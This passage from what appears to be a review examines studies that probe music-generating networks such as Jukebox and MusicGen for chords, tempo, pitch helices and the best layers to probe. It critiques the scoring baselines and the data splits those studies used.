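- There are only four sets for the augmented triads, because C–E–G♯, E–G♯–C and G♯–C–E contain the same notes.

The 144 voicings thus reduce to 40 sets of pitch classes, each belonging to only one quality. Each major, minor or diminished set would have about 193 training clips, and each augmented set about 580. A table with these 40 entries would label every test clip correctly without containing anything about what C major and D major have in common. C augmented in first inversion and E augmented in root position can be exactly the same three notes, so the test set may include copies of training clips. Labelling those copies would not require generalising across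 instruments.

The probe's hidden layer matters to this argument. Suppose the activations were just a list of 12 numbers, with a 1 for each pitch class that is sounding and a 0 for the rest. Every pitch class belongs to three of the twelve major triads (as root, third and fifth) and to three of the twelve minor triads, so the average major triad and the average minor triad are the same list, with 0.25 in every place. A linear probe could not separate major from minor, because a flat boundary between them would have to put these identical averages on opposite sides. A probe with 512 hidden units, however, has ample room to store 40 patterns.

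Probes of this second kind produced the chord scores of 0.99 for Jukebox and MusicGen. These scores are good evidence that the activations indicate which notes are sounding, whatever the instrument, but much weaker evidence that the generators represent "major" as something all major chords share. Chroma features contain no such representation and still score 0.994. For the same reason, a curve of chord scores across layers might show where the notes are easiest to read instead of where the network computes chord quality. Keeping all chords on some roots out of the training set would have helped distinguish these two possibilities.

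This is a version of a familiar problem in music research. Kanatas and colleagues point out that having the same artists in the training and test sets can substantially distort classification scores. In SynTheory, the two sets would share combinations of notes instead. The other tonal tasks would be affected too, since a random split would also put about 64 instrument versions of each scale, interval and progression in the training set.

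### Tempos outside the training range

The tempo task has a stricter split. Wei and colleagues trained the probe on the middle 70 per cent of the tempos, roughly 74 to 186 beats per minute. They mixed the slowest 15 per cent and the fastest 15 per cent together, then divided them between validation and test. A probe that had only memorised the training tempos would therefore get every test clip wrong.

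The score, however, makes this test look harder than it is. The test tempos lie in two narrow bands, about 50 to 73 and 187 to 210, with a wide gap between them. R² compares the probe's errors with the spread of the true tempos, and here the spread is very large. Consider a probe that answers 74 for every slow clip and 186 for every fast one, the nearest tempos it saw in training. Its errors range from 1 to 24 beats per minute, with a mean square of about 204. The mean squared distance of the test tempos from their own mean of 130 is about 4,740. So

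R² = 1 − 204/4,740 ≈ 0.957.

A probe can therefore score 0.957 by telling slow from fast, without distinguishing any two tempos within a band. The small, medium and large MusicGen models score 0.969, 0.956 and 0.965. The typical (root-mean-square) error is about 12 beats per minute for the small model and 14 for the medium one, and the two-answer probe's error is also about 14. Jukebox's score of 0.993 corresponds to an error of about 6, so its probe must separate tempos within the bands or at least place the bands correctly. A probe that always predicted the centre of the right band would score 0.990, but it would need to have learned that tempos continue beyond its training range.

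### Layer curves

Wei and colleagues plot one curve for each generator, averaged over the seven concepts. In general, deeper layers score better, with a slight drop near the final layers. The small MusicGen scores high at every layer. The medium and large models' scores fall steeply over the first few layers, then rise gradually and decline slightly towards the end.

These curves mostly rise until shortly before the final layer, whereas a peak at half depth would mean falling scores throughout the second half of the network. Castellon and colleagues also found that an intermediate layer of Jukebox beats the final one, but their results support using a layer near 36 of 72, while the SynTheory results for the same network support using a considerably later one. The later choice fits better with layer 53, which Donahue and colleagues used for melody.

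Between 2021 and 2024, the tasks changed from tagging, genre and emotion to music theory, the audio from 24-second recordings to four-second synthetic clips, and the probes from linear ones to ones with a hidden layer. These changes could explain the shift, but no experiment has tested them one at a time on Jukebox. The change of tasks is a likely candidate, because Kanatas and colleagues also found that performance on tonal tasks peaks in late layers of autoregressive generators.

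Like the 2021 curve, the SynTheory curves have the weakness of averaging over different tasks. The text gives no scores for individual layers and does not name the best layer for any concept, so readers cannot tell whether chords peak earlier than tempo or how far the final layer falls below the best one. The averages in the table of scores do not resolve this, because each concept's score comes from its own oracle layer. The average of seven separate maximums is at least as high as the maximum of the averaged curve, so Jukebox may not have a single layer that averages 0.984 across the concepts.

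Easy tasks also flatten an averaged curve. At their best layers, all four generators score at least 0.989 on chords and 0.972 on intervals. If many layers score nearly as high, these two concepts barely affect the curve's shape, which then mainly follows harder tasks such as notes and progressions. Wei and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about difficulty because handcrafted features did nearly as well as MusicGen. They called for harder tests that combine concepts, such as identifying a progression while its tempo varies.

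Wei and colleagues expected larger models, which produce better music, to represent it better too, so they were surprised that the small MusicGen outperformed its larger versions. They suggest that the small model may encode the concepts more efficiently. Another possible explanation is that the probe settings were fixed, and settings that suit vectors of 1,024 numbers may suit vectors of 2,048 less well. Vector length alone cannot explain the result, though, because Jukebox has the longest vectors, with 4,800 numbers, and the highest average score, and the large MusicGen scores better than the medium one.

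## Pitch and chords inside MusicGen and Jukebox

The SynTheory scores show that a probe can identify notes and chords from the activations of both generators. They don't measure how those activations are arranged, for example whether all major chords lie on one side of a boundary or whether notes an octave apart lie close together. Two 2024 workshop papers studied this arrangement for chords and notes in MusicGen, and a 2026 study looked for a spiral of pitches in Jukebox and MusicGen.

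### Chord root and chord quality

Ma, Li and Xia (2024), in *Do Music LLMs Learn Symbolic Concepts?*, probed MusicGen and MERT, a network trained to fill in hidden stretches of a recording. They found that both networks represent pitch and chord root, and do so markedly better in deeper layers. Both also retained pitch better than instrument timbre, and chord root better than chord quality. Ma and Xia (2024), in *Exploring the Internal Mechanisms of Music LLMs*, examined root and quality more closely by feeding MusicGen single chords. Chord quality was among the concepts that were not easily linearly separable in MusicGen's representations.

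Pitch probing probably improves with depth partly because the layers combine information across time steps. Each time step in MusicGen covers 20 milliseconds of sound. The notes C3 and C♯3 vibrate at about 131 and 139 cycles a second, so they drift apart by only a sixth of a cycle in that time. They need about 130 milliseconds, or six to seven time steps, to drift apart by a full cycle. Self-attention can combine information over that many steps, and each further layer can do so again. But much of the pitch information is already present in the codec's output, from which Wei and colleagues could identify most notes.

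Pitch also stays useful through the upper layers, because a held note's next audio codes depend on it. MERT's training rewards pitch information more directly. According to Kanatas and colleagues, one of its training targets is a constant-Q spectrum, whose frequency bands are spaced like musical notes. But they also found that networks of MERT's type do best on tonal tasks at about 30 per cent of their depth, much earlier than generators such as MusicGen. A deeper layer may therefore mean something different in each of the two networks that Ma, Li and Xia compared.

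The result for chord root may be largely the same finding as the result for pitch. A major or minor triad contains exactly one perfect fifth, and the lower note of that fifth is the root. Suppose again that the activations were a list of 12 numbers, with a 1 for each pitch class that is sounding. For each possible root r, a linear probe could compute

score(r) = x(r) + x(r + 7),

counting semitones upwards and starting again after 12. For C major (C, E, G), the score for C is 2, because both C and G are sounding. No other root scores more than 1. The same rule works for all 24 major and minor triads. A probe can therefore read the root from any layer that lists the notes clearly, even if the network has never singled out one of them as the root.

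No such rule exists for quality because, averaged over all roots, major and minor triads give the same list of notes. A probe should therefore read root better than quality even from a network that merely lists notes, so the difference can be explained without assuming that the network favors roots over qualities. The parallel with pitch and timbre may also be superficial, since timbre is a property of the sound and quality is a relation between notes.

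This also explains how Ma and Xia could have had difficulty while Wei and colleagues, whose probes had a hidden layer, got near-perfect scores for chord quality in MusicGen.

### Adding directions for other concepts

Ma and Xia then used a method they call probe-via-intervene, in which they added directions associated with other musical concepts to MusicGen's residual stream and probed its activations again. The probes did substantially better, even when Ma and Xia intervened in only one attention head across all layers. (An attention head is one of several self-attention units that run in parallel within a layer, each with its own weights.) Kanatas and colleagues describe the added directions as those for the root and the third, the note that distinguishes C–E–G from C–E♭–G. They take the result to suggest that chord quality "is encoded but not readily accessible".

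Whether that interpretation is right depends on how the added vector varies from chord to chord. Consider first a vector v that is the same for every chord. A linear probe placed directly after the addition would compute

W(h + v) + b = Wh + (b + Wv),

which is the old probe with a different constant. The addition would change nothing that training could not already have changed. Any gain would have to come from later layers, which process the shifted vector in a nonlinear way. Since v carries no information about which chord is sounding, the information behind the gain must already have been in the activations. In this case "encoded but not readily accessible" is a fair description.

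Suppose the experimenter instead matches the added vector to each chord, adding the directions for C and E when C major is playing and those for C and E♭ when C minor is playing. The experimenter has then supplied the information, because the two directions together determine the answer.

Even so, later layers would have to combine the root and third to determine whether a chord is major or minor. Over all 12 roots, each root and each third occurs once among the major triads and once among the minor ones. Adding one vector for the root and another for the third therefore moves the average major chord and the average minor chord by the same amount, so the additions alone cannot put the two groups on opposite sides of a flat boundary. A gain would show that MusicGen's layers can compute chord quality when they receive a clear root and third, but not that they do so without this help.

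An experiment with mismatched vectors could distinguish the two cases. For example, the experiment could play C major while adding the directions for C and E♭. If the probe outputs "minor", the vectors are determining its output. If it still outputs "major", they have only made the chord being played easier to read. A random vector of the same length would be a second useful comparison, because any large disturbance might change what a probe can separate.

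The scores of Wei and colleagues' nonlinear probes left little doubt that the information needed to identify chord quality is present. Ma and Xia add evidence that MusicGen does not normally combine this information into a strong, separate direction for chord quality. This is plausible because MusicGen's task is to predict the next audio codes, which depend on which notes are sounding, and the label "minor" adds nothing once those notes are known. Ma and Xia's intervention does not show which layers represent chord quality, because it acts in every layer, and a late layer receives the effects of all the earlier additions.

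The improvement Ma and colleagues report is also in the probe's score, not in the music MusicGen generates. In *Harmonic Circuit*, Yu and Xia (2026) count this study among those that explain how a model represents music without tracing how the model produces it.

### The pitch helix

Two notes can be close because they are near in pitch, like C4 and C♯4, or because they share a name, like C4 and C5. In 1982 the psychologist Roger Shepard represented both kinds of closeness with a spiral that rises with pitch and makes one turn per octave, so that every C lies directly above the last. In *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?*, Yagi, Takamichi and colleagues searched for this spiral in the activations of Jukebox and the large version of MusicGen.

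They used isolated notes from SynTheory, 36 for each of 92 instruments, covering the three octaves from C3 to B5. For one instrument and one layer, the procedure was as follows:

1. Run each note through the generator and average the layer's activations over time. This gives 36 vectors.
2. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the 36 vectors vary most, and keep the top five.
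3. Choose three of the five directions. There are ten ways to do this, and each gives 36 points in three-dimensional space.
4. Fit a helix to each set of points and keep the best of the ten fits.

The fitted curve gives a position for every note p, numbered from 1 to 36 in semitones:

y(p) = h(p) · c + r(p) · (cos θ(p) · u + sin θ(p) · v).

Here c is the direction of the central axis, and u and v span the plane in which the curve turns. The height h(p) and the radius r(p) each change linearly with p, so the helix may widen or narrow like a cone. The angle is θ(p) = ω(p − p₀), where p₀ sets the starting point and ω sets how fast the curve turns. One turn per octave corresponds to ω = 2π/12 = π/6.

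The fit score, called helicality, is the inverse of the mean squared distance between the points x(p) and the curve:

helicality = 1 / [(1/36) · Σ |x(p) − y(p)|²].

A higher score means a closer fit, and each instrument is scored at the layer where it fits best. The mean over instruments was 2.28 for Jukebox and 1.16 for MusicGen, compared with 0.371 for random points. Every instrument scored higher than the random points in both models. In Jukebox, scores ranged from 0.812 for the ocarina to 9.410 for the Hammond organ, with most between 1 and 3.

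Principal component analysis does not use the note names, so it cannot fit a helix to them as a trained probe might. But only pitch varies among the 36 notes of one instrument, so the main directions of variation naturally relate to pitch. In ordinary music, where rhythm, instruments and loudness also vary, the same helix could be a minor feature of the activations.

### The random reference

The comparison with random points favored the real activations. Each instrument's score for Jukebox is the best of 720 fits, from ten projections at each of 72 layers. For the random reference, Yagi and colleagues generated 100 sets of uniform random points in three dimensions, which had a mean score of 0.371 ± 0.014. They don't describe selecting among projections or layers for these sets.

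The advantage turns out to be small. If 0.014 is the standard deviation between random sets, the best of 720 independent sets would score about

0.371 + 3.15 × 0.014 ≈ 0.415.

Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the fits to real activations are not independent and the effective number of tries is lower. Picking the best fit does not explain these results, since the worst instrument scored 0.812 and even the worst of the artificial tones that Yagi and colleagues also tested scored 0.583.

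A more serious weakness is that random points have no order, so any arrangement that puts the notes in order beats them, whether or not it forms a spiral. The score also depends on the scale of the coordinates. A random score of 0.371 means a mean squared distance of 2.70, as expected if each of the three axes has a variance of 1, for a total of 3, and the helix captures about a tenth of that total by chance. On that assumption, the scores convert as follows.

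| Points | Score | Mean squared distance | Variance captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.371 | 2.70 | 10% |
| Notes in a straight line on one axis, nothing captured on the other two (calculated) | 0.500 | 2.00 | 33% |
| Pure tone, Jukebox | 0.619 | 1.62 | 46% |
| Ocarina, Jukebox | 0.812 | 1.23 | 59% |
| Mean of instruments, MusicGen | 1.16 | 0.86 | 71% |
| Mean of instruments, Jukebox | 2.28 | 0.44 | 85% |
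| Best artificial tone, Jukebox | 7.744 | 0.13 | 96% |
| Hammond organ, Jukebox | 9.410 | 0.11 | 96% |

(For the two means the conversion is only approximate, because a few very high scores pull up an average of inverses.)

A layer that arranged the notes in a line from low to high, with no circular structure, would score 0.5 or slightly more, well above the reference. Yagi and colleagues treat any instrument that exceeds 0.371 as showing a helix. A pure tone passes with 0.619, yet they conclude from the same score that signals without harmonics do not form a helix. The threshold is evidently too low. The Jukebox mean and the best tones score far above what a straight line can reach, which is good evidence that many instruments have some circular structure, but it does not support the claim that all of them do.

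A better baseline would be to shuffle the order of the 36 notes and repeat the whole search over projections and layers. Fitting a straight line to the same points would then show how much the turning improves the fit.

A helix can also score well without repeating at the octave. The search allowed ω between π/6 and π/2 in either direction, or 12 to 4 semitones per turn. Shepard's helix, which turns once every 12 semitones, is at the slow end of that range. A curve that turns once every seven semitones could fit well while placing C beneath G instead of beneath the next C. Yagi and colleagues show one turn per octave for the Hammond organ but two for the clean electric guitar, which puts C and F♯ at the same angle even though they are as far apart as two pitch classes can be. A claim about octaves therefore depends as much on the rate of turning as on the score.

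### Timbre and abstract pitch

Yagi and colleagues synthesised tones from 137 combinations of harmonics and subharmonics to find out which parts of a sound produce the helix. Harmonics are components at whole multiples of a tone's basic frequency, and the subharmonics were at a half, a third and a quarter of it. In a regression, components at octave distances (a quarter, a half, 2, 4 and 8 times the basic frequency) tended to raise the score, and the others tended to lower it. The same octave components raised the score more when they grew weaker with distance from the basic frequency, as they tend to in natural sounds.

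Overlap between spectra could produce much of this pattern. The best tone had components at ½, 1, 2, 4 and 8 times its basic frequency. At C3, it contains C2, C3, C4, C5 and C6. At C4, it contains C3 to C7, so the two notes share four of their five components. At G3, it shares none with C3. Any system that places similar spectra close together, including a plain spectrogram, would therefore group octaves. Adding a third harmonic works against this pattern by bringing C and G closer, because the third harmonic of C3 and the second harmonic of G3 are both G4. A pure tone has only one component, so it shares none with the same tone an octave higher.

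If Jukebox represented pitch class abstractly, C4 and C5 should be neighbours on any instrument, and a pure tone should form a helix too. The pure tone's low score is only weak evidence against this, because Jukebox may handle pure tones badly simply because they are rare in music. Jukebox and MusicGen have different codecs, but their scores across instruments correlate at 0.59, and their rankings of the artificial tones correlate at 0.78. This agreement also fits an acoustic explanation, since the sounds themselves seem to determine much of how clear the helix is. By contrast, the model in *Emergent Tonal Structure in Learned Chord Embeddings* (2026) learned a circle-of-fifths arrangement from chord co-occurrence, which reflects musical practice rather than the properties of single sounds.

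The analysis also fits the principal components and helix axes separately for each instrument, so all 92 helices could fit well but point in different directions. An abstract representation of pitch would need shared axes, so that C4 on a flute lies near C4 on a piano. Fitting the components and the helix on some instruments and testing them on the rest would show whether the axes are shared. Wei and colleagues' note probe worked across all 92 instruments, which is some evidence that they are, but weak evidence if the clips were split at random.

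Yagi and colleagues leave open whether the helix originates in the transformer or before it. Running the same fit on a spectrogram, the codec's output and an untrained network would help answer that.

### Half depth, later layers and the last

The best evidence that the transformer contributes to the helix is the depth at which the scores peak. In Jukebox, the mean score over instruments peaks in the deeper layers, whereas a helix that came entirely from overlapping spectra in the input would be expected to be clearest in the early layers and then fade. The scores for the five best artificial tones peak at layers 52, 51, 50, 56 and 53 of 72, a relative depth of 0.69 to 0.78. These layers are 14 to 20 above the middle layer and include layer 53, which Donahue and colleagues had chosen for melody.

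The five worst-scoring tones peak at layers 21, 36, 1, 0 and 0, with the pure tone at 21. These peak layers carry little information, because scores of about 0.6 are close to what a simple ordering of the notes would give, and small fluctuations can determine which layer scores highest.

For notes and chord roots, the results favour layers past the halfway point, which agrees with Ma, Li and Xia's finding that deeper MusicGen layers gave better readings. Chord quality does not follow the same pattern, because a linear probe has trouble detecting it for reasons unrelated to depth. Jukebox's peaks at layers 50 to 56 imply that its final layer scored lower on those five tones, but the peaks alone are not enough to tell by how much.

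## Twelve models compared in 2026: which layer is best for which task

The studies of Jukebox and MusicGen used methods too different for their layer curves to be compared directly. Kanatas and colleagues partly solved this problem by testing 12 pre-trained music models on the same 15 tasks, with a small probe of the same size at every layer. Only five of the models generate music. The models have 293 layers in total, and 14 of the tasks need a probe, which makes about 4,000 combinations of layer and task.

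| Training method | Models (number of layers) | Generate music? |
|---|---|---|
| Masked prediction | MERT small (12) and large (24), MusicFM (12), MuQ (12), OMAR-RQ (24) | No |
| Autoregression | MusicGen small (24), medium (48) and large (48), YuE small (24) and large (32) | Yes |
| Contrast | CLAP (21), Myna (12) | No |

### Three training methods

Masked models fill in hidden stretches of music using what comes before and after them. They differ mainly in what they predict. For example, MusicFM predicts codes computed from a coarse spectrum, while OMAR-RQ predicts codes from four kinds of features, including the constant-Q spectrum.

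One of the autoregressive models, YuE (2025), turns lyrics into whole songs. Its codec, X-Codec, mixes in features from a network pre-trained on speech, so YuE's codes carry more processed information than the EnCodec codes that MusicGen uses. Kanatas and colleagues gave both models only audio codes, without lyrics or a text description.

Contrastive models learn to give similar vectors to two things that belong together. CLAP matches recordings with their captions, and Myna matches two partly masked versions of the same track. Kong, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent musical properties of a transformer under contrastive self-supervised learning*, trained a network of this type on pairs of four-second segments from the same song, with the loss

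loss = −log [ exp(s(A, B)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(A, k)/τ) ].

Here s is the similarity of two vectors, A and B come from the same song, k runs over segments of other songs, and τ is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls as A moves closer to B and away from the other segments.

### Fifteen tasks

The three tonal tasks are identifying the key of electronic dance tracks, the pitch of single notes, and the chords in 1,217 songs. The two rhythm tasks are locating the beats and the downbeats, the first beat of each bar. The one timbre task is identifying the instrument family. Eight "semantic" tasks cover genre, emotion, five sets of tags, and the function of a passage, such as verse or chorus. The last task needs no probe because Kanatas and colleagues compare vectors directly with human judgements of which songs sound alike.

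The probe has one hidden layer of 512 units, like the one Wei and colleagues used for SynTheory. The recordings are mostly real music, so a chord probe has to identify chords despite drums, singing and changes of harmony.

### Where each kind of task peaks

| Training method | Tonal tasks | Semantic tasks | Rhythm tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked prediction | About 30% of depth | About 53% | About 64% |
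| Autoregression | Towards the deepest layers | Intermediate band | Intermediate band |
| Contrast | Earlier than the other tasks | Near the end | Near the end |

In a masked model with 24 layers, these percentages correspond to about layers 7, 13 and 15. In the generators, the intermediate band tends to narrow as models get larger.

For keys and chords, the best layers come well before the middle in masked models and well after it in generators, so half depth is a poor guess in both large groups. Kanatas and colleagues also found that intermediate layers consistently beat the final layer in both groups, so the best layers in generators are late but not last. This agrees with the results for Jukebox, where later layers suited melody and pitch.

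Despite the late tonal peak, generators can represent key about as well as self-supervised encoders. On the GiantSteps dance tracks, a probe on YuE scored 67.0, compared with 65.6 for MERT, 65.0 for MuQ and 63.9 for MusicFM, even though YuE received codes from only one of its codebooks. Jukebox's layer 36 scored 66.7 in 2021. With 604 test tracks, the standard error is about two points, so these models are roughly level. CLAP scored 16.0, barely more than the 15.0 for always answering "F minor", possibly because captions rarely mention a key.

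Kanatas and colleagues point out that the groups differ in data, architecture and size as well as training method, and the five autoregressive models come from only two projects. They call the ordering of task families coarse and fragile, and it does not identify the best layer for a given model and task.

Pooling may be another difference, since in part of their analysis they average over time in masked and contrastive models but take the last vector in generators. Kong and colleagues' 12-layer network has an extra token that summarises the clip, and a linear probe for musical key at the final layer scored 50.9 on that token and 62.2 on the average of all the tokens. The choice of pooling made a difference of 11 points, which is larger than most of the differences between layers in the 12-model comparison.

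Kong and colleagues also compared attention in layers 3, 6, 9 and 12, and found that it stayed mostly between neighbouring moments in the early layers but spread over the whole four seconds in the deeper ones. Early layers could therefore be enough for a single note or chord, which needs little context. But the reach of attention cannot explain the order by itself, because the generators' attention can also reach back over many time steps and their tonal peak comes late.

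### Two masked models, task by task

*Layer-wise Investigation of Large-Scale Self-Supervised Music Representation Models* (Zhou, Zhu and Chen) gives the best layer for each task in two of the masked models, both of which have 12 layers.

| Task | Best layer, MusicFM | Best layer, MuQ |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | 1 | 1 |
| Pitch of single notes | 1 | 2 |
| Instrument | 3 | 3 |
| Key | 3 | 5 |
| Genre | 5 | 6 |
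| Emotion | 5 | 6 |
| Singing technique | 6 | 7 |
| Section of the song | 6 | 9 |

Probe performance for key peaks at 25 and 42 per cent of the model's depth, on either side of the 30 per cent that Kanatas and colleagues give for tonal tasks as a group. Performance for single notes peaks even earlier, so the best layer varies a fair amount among tonal tasks. Performance for song sections, which are musical structure in the everyday sense, peaks latest. The two studies agree, but they share both models, the probe design and several datasets, so their results are not independent.

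Neither model generates music, so these results can't show where a generator represents key, only that a peak before the final layer isn't unique to generators.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how closely each layer's vectors resemble the network's input, using a method that looks for matching directions in two sets of vectors. The resemblance fell from layer to layer. Earlier research had found that it rises again towards the end in networks trained to reproduce their input. Since Zhou and colleagues found no such rise, a return to the input doesn't explain why the last layers of MusicFM and MuQ score low.

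Their comparison with simple audio features is less useful because the baseline probe probably failed to learn the task. It used chroma and spectrum features and scored 15.0 on key, the same as always answering "F minor", whereas Castellon and colleagues got 56.5 from chroma features alone on the same collection. MuQ's score of 66.9 is therefore a smaller improvement over simple features than it appears.

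### The cost of always using the same depth

Kanatas and colleagues measured how much using a fixed layer lowers performance. For each model and task, they subtracted the fixed layer's score from the oracle layer's score, then averaged the differences.

| Fixed choice | Masked models | Autoregressive models | Tasks with under 1,000 training clips | Tasks with 6,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
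| Final layer | 3.5 | 6.3 | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| Middle layer | 1.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

For someone who has to pick a layer without testing any, the middle layer is a better choice than the last. It scores 2.5 percentage points higher in masked models and 2.9 points higher in generators. But in generators, it still scores 3.4 points below the best layer.

Across all models, the middle layer matched the best layer in only 7 per cent of model-task combinations, the same share as the final layer. Given the number of layers in each model, a random pick would find the best one about 5 per cent of the time. The middle layer does well on average because it is rarely far from the best.

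The averages say little about harmony, because only three of the 15 tasks are tonal. Suppose that in a generator the middle layer beat the final one by five points on each of the 12 other tasks and lost by five points on each tonal task. The average would still favour the middle layer, by

(12 × 5 − 3 × 5) / 15 = 3 points,

almost exactly the real difference. These per-task numbers are invented, but Kanatas and colleagues do report that fixed depths perform poorly on key and chord tasks.

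In the last two columns of the table, the final layer trails the middle one by 5.9 points on tasks with few training clips, but by only 1.1 points on tasks with many. One explanation is that the final layer contains much of the same information, and the middle layer encodes it better in the sense that a probe needs fewer examples to learn it. But the columns cover different tasks, so the kind of task could also explain the difference. Training the same probe on a growing share of one dataset would isolate the effect of the amount of data.

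Larger losses occur elsewhere in audio. *Listening at the Right Layer* reports that, across encoders for speech and other sound, using the final layer lowered scores by at least 10 points in about half of the encoder-task pairs.

### Intrinsic dimension

Kanatas and colleagues then looked for properties of the activations that they could use to pick a good layer without labels. The most successful property for non-tonal tasks was intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of variables that can describe a set of points. A rolled-up sheet of paper takes up three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is 2 because two numbers are enough to locate any point on it.

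They estimated it with a method from Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point, the method finds the distances r₁ and r₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours and computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. If the points are spread evenly around each location, the share of points with a ratio below μ is

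F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d),

where d is the intrinsic dimension. Solving for d gives

d = −ln(1 − F(μ)) / ln μ.

The median ratio μ gives a quick estimate of the dimension, d = ln 2 / ln μ, because F is 0.5 at the median. A median of 1.41 means about two dimensions, and a median of 1.07 means about ten, since the two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away in a high-dimensional set. Facco and colleagues fit a line to the ratios instead of using the median, and got 2.01 for 2,500 points on a rolled-up sheet. They also warn that small random noise can raise the estimate when the points lie close together.

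For the music models, each point is the vector of one 15-second clip, and the 10,000 clips come from different tracks. A high intrinsic dimension means that a layer's vectors differ from clip to clip in many independent ways. In the generators, intrinsic dimension peaks at an intermediate depth, and the peak is sharper in larger models. Kanatas and colleagues found that semantic and rhythm probes score best in the same band of layers.

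To measure the agreement, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the layers on two lists. For n layers without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ D² / (n(n² − 1)),

where D is the difference between a layer's two ranks. An invented example with five layers:

| Layer | Genre accuracy | Intrinsic dimension | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 63% | 14 | 0 |
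| 3 | 71% | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | 74% | 17 | 1 |
| 5 | 66% | 15 | 0 |

The squared differences sum to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Despite this high correlation, the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension is layer 3, which is three points worse than layer 4. Picking layers by intrinsic dimension can therefore narrow the search but may miss the best one.

For the real non-tonal tasks, the average correlation with intrinsic dimension was 0.76. Kanatas and colleagues report correlations from 0.65 to 0.97 in the autoregressive models, with the measure working best in the larger ones.

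### Curvature

Curvature describes how a layer's vectors change during a clip. If zₜ is the vector at time step t, the step to the next vector is vₜ = zₜ₊₁ − zₜ, and the curvature is the average angle between successive steps:

C = average of arccos[ (vₜ₊₁ · vₜ) / (|vₜ₊₁| |vₜ|) ].

A path through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) is straight, so its angle is 0°. If it goes from (1, 0) to (1, 1) instead, the angle is 90°, and if it turns back to (0, 0), the angle is 180°. Independent random vectors in a space with many dimensions would give about 120°, because each step tends to undo part of the previous one.

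Layers with straighter paths tended to do better on non-tonal tasks. The link was most consistent for rhythm, where the correlations for beats and downbeats were negative in every masked model and every generator. They averaged −0.69 for beats and −0.76 for downbeats in masked models, and −0.68 and −0.67 in generators.

These correlations don't show that high dimension or low curvature makes a layer useful. Two curves that both rise and then fall with depth will correlate whatever the reason for their shape, and some of the correlations weakened or changed sign when Kanatas and colleagues controlled for depth. They suggest training models with these properties built in to test whether the properties have any effect.

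The measures are also poor at comparing models. Effective rank, which counts the directions that carry a substantial share of the variation, had a correlation of 0.82 with the length of a model's vectors but only 0.02 with how well its best layers performed.

### Transposition

On the tonal tasks, intrinsic dimension, curvature and the other standard measures showed weak correlations whose sign varied between models. One reason is that a measure such as intrinsic dimension gives a single curve per model, and a curve that peaks where genre and rhythm do can't also match tasks that peak much later. Intrinsic dimension also counts a layer's dimensions of variation regardless of what they encode. Musical key might account for only one or two of them, so a layer could lose it with hardly any change in the total.

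Other measures give higher scores to layers whose vectors stay the same when someone adds noise to a clip or changes its volume. A key detector needs the vector to change predictably when the music moves to a different key. Such a representation is equivariant to transposition, the shift of every note by the same interval.

Kanatas and colleagues therefore built a measure called pitch-transposition equivariance, adapting a training method from *STONE* (2024), a key estimator that learns from unlabelled recordings. It works as follows:

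1. Take a clip x and a copy Tₖx, transposed by k semitones.
2. Apply the same linear probe to the layer's vector for each clip. The probe outputs twelve positive numbers, y[0] to y[11], that add up to one.
3. Convert the twelve numbers into a single point in the plane, written as a complex number: ŷ = Σ y[q] · e^(−2πi·7q/12).
4. Multiply the point for the transposed clip by the complex conjugate of the point for the original, and rescale the result to length one. Its angle is the difference between the two points' angles.
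5. Measure the distance from the result to the correct answer, e^(−2πi·7k/12).

The 7 arranges the pitch classes around a circle in steps of a perfect fifth (C, G, D and so on). If the probe puts all its weight on C for the original clip and on G for a copy a fifth higher, the second point lies 30° from the first. That is the correct angle for k = 7, so the distance is zero. C and C♯ are 150° apart, although they are neighbours on a piano. This arrangement suits the study of keys because C major shares six of its seven notes with G major but only two with C♯ major.

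The final score is 1 − d/2, where d is the root-mean-square distance over all clips and transpositions. If the probe always made the same error, the scores would be:

| Error in the transposition | Angle | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0° | 0 | 1 |
| A fifth | 30° | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Two semitones | 60° | 1 | 0.50 |
| One semitone | 150° | 1.93 | 0.03 |
| Six semitones | 180° | 2 | 0 |

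Random angles would score about 0.29, and a probe that ignored transposition altogether about 0.26, so a score of 0.3 means almost nothing.

The measure's correlation with tonal scores averaged 0.80 across all the models. By task, the average was 0.87 for pitch, 0.83 for key, 0.59 for chord roots and 0.63 for triads. This measure was also the only one that ranked different models consistently on tonal tasks.

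This success is less surprising than it looks, because the measure is itself a probe, which Kanatas and colleagues trained separately at each layer on about 7,000 clips and 11 transpositions. It needs no human labels, but its task is close to key detection. *Multi-Class-Token Transformer for Multitask Self-supervised Music Information Retrieval* (2025) reports that a network trained with the same distance matched the best supervised methods at classifying keys. So the correlation mostly shows that two ways of probing for tonal information favour the same layers. Because the second probe is linear and uses different recordings, this is still useful evidence that the tonal layer curves do not depend entirely on the 512-unit probe or on one labelled dataset.

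### Shortlisting layers

Kanatas and colleagues tested whether the measures are good enough for choosing layers. They ranked each model's layers by the measure that best suited the task family, then trained probes on only the top layer or the top three. When they used three layers, they kept the best of the three scores.

| Method | Gap in masked models | Gap in autoregressive models | Matched or beat the oracle layer |
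|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked layer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 15% |
| Best of the top three | 0.2 | 0.4 | 58% |
| Average of the top three layers' vectors | 0.4 | 0.1 | 41% |
| Middle layer | 1.0 | 3.4 | 7% |

It is fair to compare the middle layer with the top-ranked layer, because each takes a single probe. In generators, choosing the top-ranked layer instead of the middle one cuts the gap from 3.4 points to 0.9, while in masked models it cuts the gap by less than half a point. Taking the best of the three top-ranked layers allows two more chances to find a good layer. Comparing that result with the best of three evenly spaced layers would show how much the ranking itself contributes.

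Kanatas and colleagues chose the measure for each task family after seeing which one agreed best with the probe scores, so the gaps of 0.9 and 0.4 points are somewhat optimistic for a new model or task. Choosing the measures on some of the models and testing them on the others would give a better estimate. The bias is probably small for generators, where intrinsic dimension was the strongest measure for non-tonal tasks overall and the transposition measure was the only consistent one for tonal tasks.

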